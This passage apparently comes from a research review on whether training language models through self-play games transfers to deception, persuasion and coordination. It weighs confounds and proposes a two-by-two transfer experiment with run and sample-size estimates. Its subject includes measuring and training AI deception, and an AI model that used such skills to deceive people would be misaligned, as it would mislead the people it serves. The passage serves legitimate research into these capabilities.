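Training on a trading game improved the model's performance in Truth and Deception, a deception game, by 33 points, but training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no conversation or hidden information, improved it by 30. At most about 3 points can be specific to negotiation, and a difference that small may be chance. When the three versions trained on one game each played Truth and Deception against one another, the trading version won most often, with 55.8% of its games, compared with 48.7% for tic-tac-toe and 45.4% for poker. This hints at a small benefit specific to negotiation, but the win rates don't show whether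 it came from deceiving better or from catching lies.

Much of the shared improvement probably came from learning to make valid moves. The base model had learned only to predict text, and it did worse at tic-tac-toe than a program that moved at random (17.5% against 24.5%). A win takes at least five moves, but the model's practice games averaged 1.7 moves before training. They averaged 9.6 afterward.

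Format-following can't explain everything, because the training also raised the base model's average on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5. Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to play poker against fixed opponents instead of themselves. The copy trained against Gemini learned to win 62.5% of its games, so it must have mastered the format, but it averaged only 33.4 on the eight tests. Self-play on poker alone raised the average to 43.4. The researchers attribute the gains to reasoning habits such as working through cases one by one, which GPT-4.1 identified in 72% of the games it examined from late in training and 71% of the mathematics solutions.

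Better reasoning is as much of a confound as better formatting. Formatting is a bigger problem for base models than for instruction-tuned models, which already follow formats well and gained only about 2 points on the same eight tests. Ramesh et al. and Cheng & You both started from instruction-tuned models, so better formatting is less likely to explain their results, but better reasoning still could.

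### A two-by-two experiment

None of these studies trains coordination and then tests persuasion or deception, or the other way round. The experiment that would fill this gap trains copies of one model on different tasks and gives every copy both tests:

| Copy trained on | Coordination test | Persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Direct gain | Transfer |
| Persuasion | Transfer | Direct gain |
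| Unrelated task | Control | Control |

Suppose persuasion training raises the persuasion score by 14 points, coordination training raises it by 6, and training on an unrelated task, the control, raises it by 4. Persuasion training then adds 10 points beyond the control and coordination training adds 2, so the transfer is 2/10, or 20%. If both skills rely on the same competence, transfer should be near 100% in both directions. If the skills are separate, it should be near 0, and if they share only a core, it should fall somewhere in between. The comparison is fair only if each kind of training improves its own skill by a similar amount. Otherwise, low transfer may just mean that the coordination training was weak.

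Sudoku as the unrelated task would control for reasoning but not for keeping track of a long conversation. The half-map mazes would be a better match. One copy could learn to solve them with a partner, while the control copy learns to solve them alone with both half-maps, in the same format and over the same number of turns.

The tests should use games that no copy has trained on, with unfamiliar partners and listeners. Each copy also needs a second test of the skill it was trained on, such as Hanabi for a model trained on mazes, to check that it learned the skill and not just one game. At least one listener should be like the program in MindGames, which responds only to the right facts, because a model can persuade casual listeners just by writing more.

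Deception needs its own score, with separate results for liars and honest players, because SocialGym's pooled playbook affected the two sides differently. Explicitly permitting lies and counting refusals separately are especially important here, because a model that has practised sharing everything it knows may have become less willing to lie.

If win rates are near 50%, each copy would have to play about 1,600 games for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 9,800 for a 2-point one. The result might still depend on luck in a single training run, so each row of the table needs several runs. Five per row would make 15 in total. SPIRAL's training took about 25 hours per run for a model with 4 billion parameters, on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, 15 runs would take one such machine about 16 days, which many research groups could afford. The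 results might not hold for the largest models, but they would provide a direct comparison that none of the studies described here makes.

A fourth copy could be trained on theory of mind alone, using questions like the one about the pencil box. If it improved more than the control at both coordination and persuasion, theory of mind would probably be part of what the two skills share. If the other copies showed transfer and this one didn't, the shared part would more likely be something else, such as keeping track of a long conversation.
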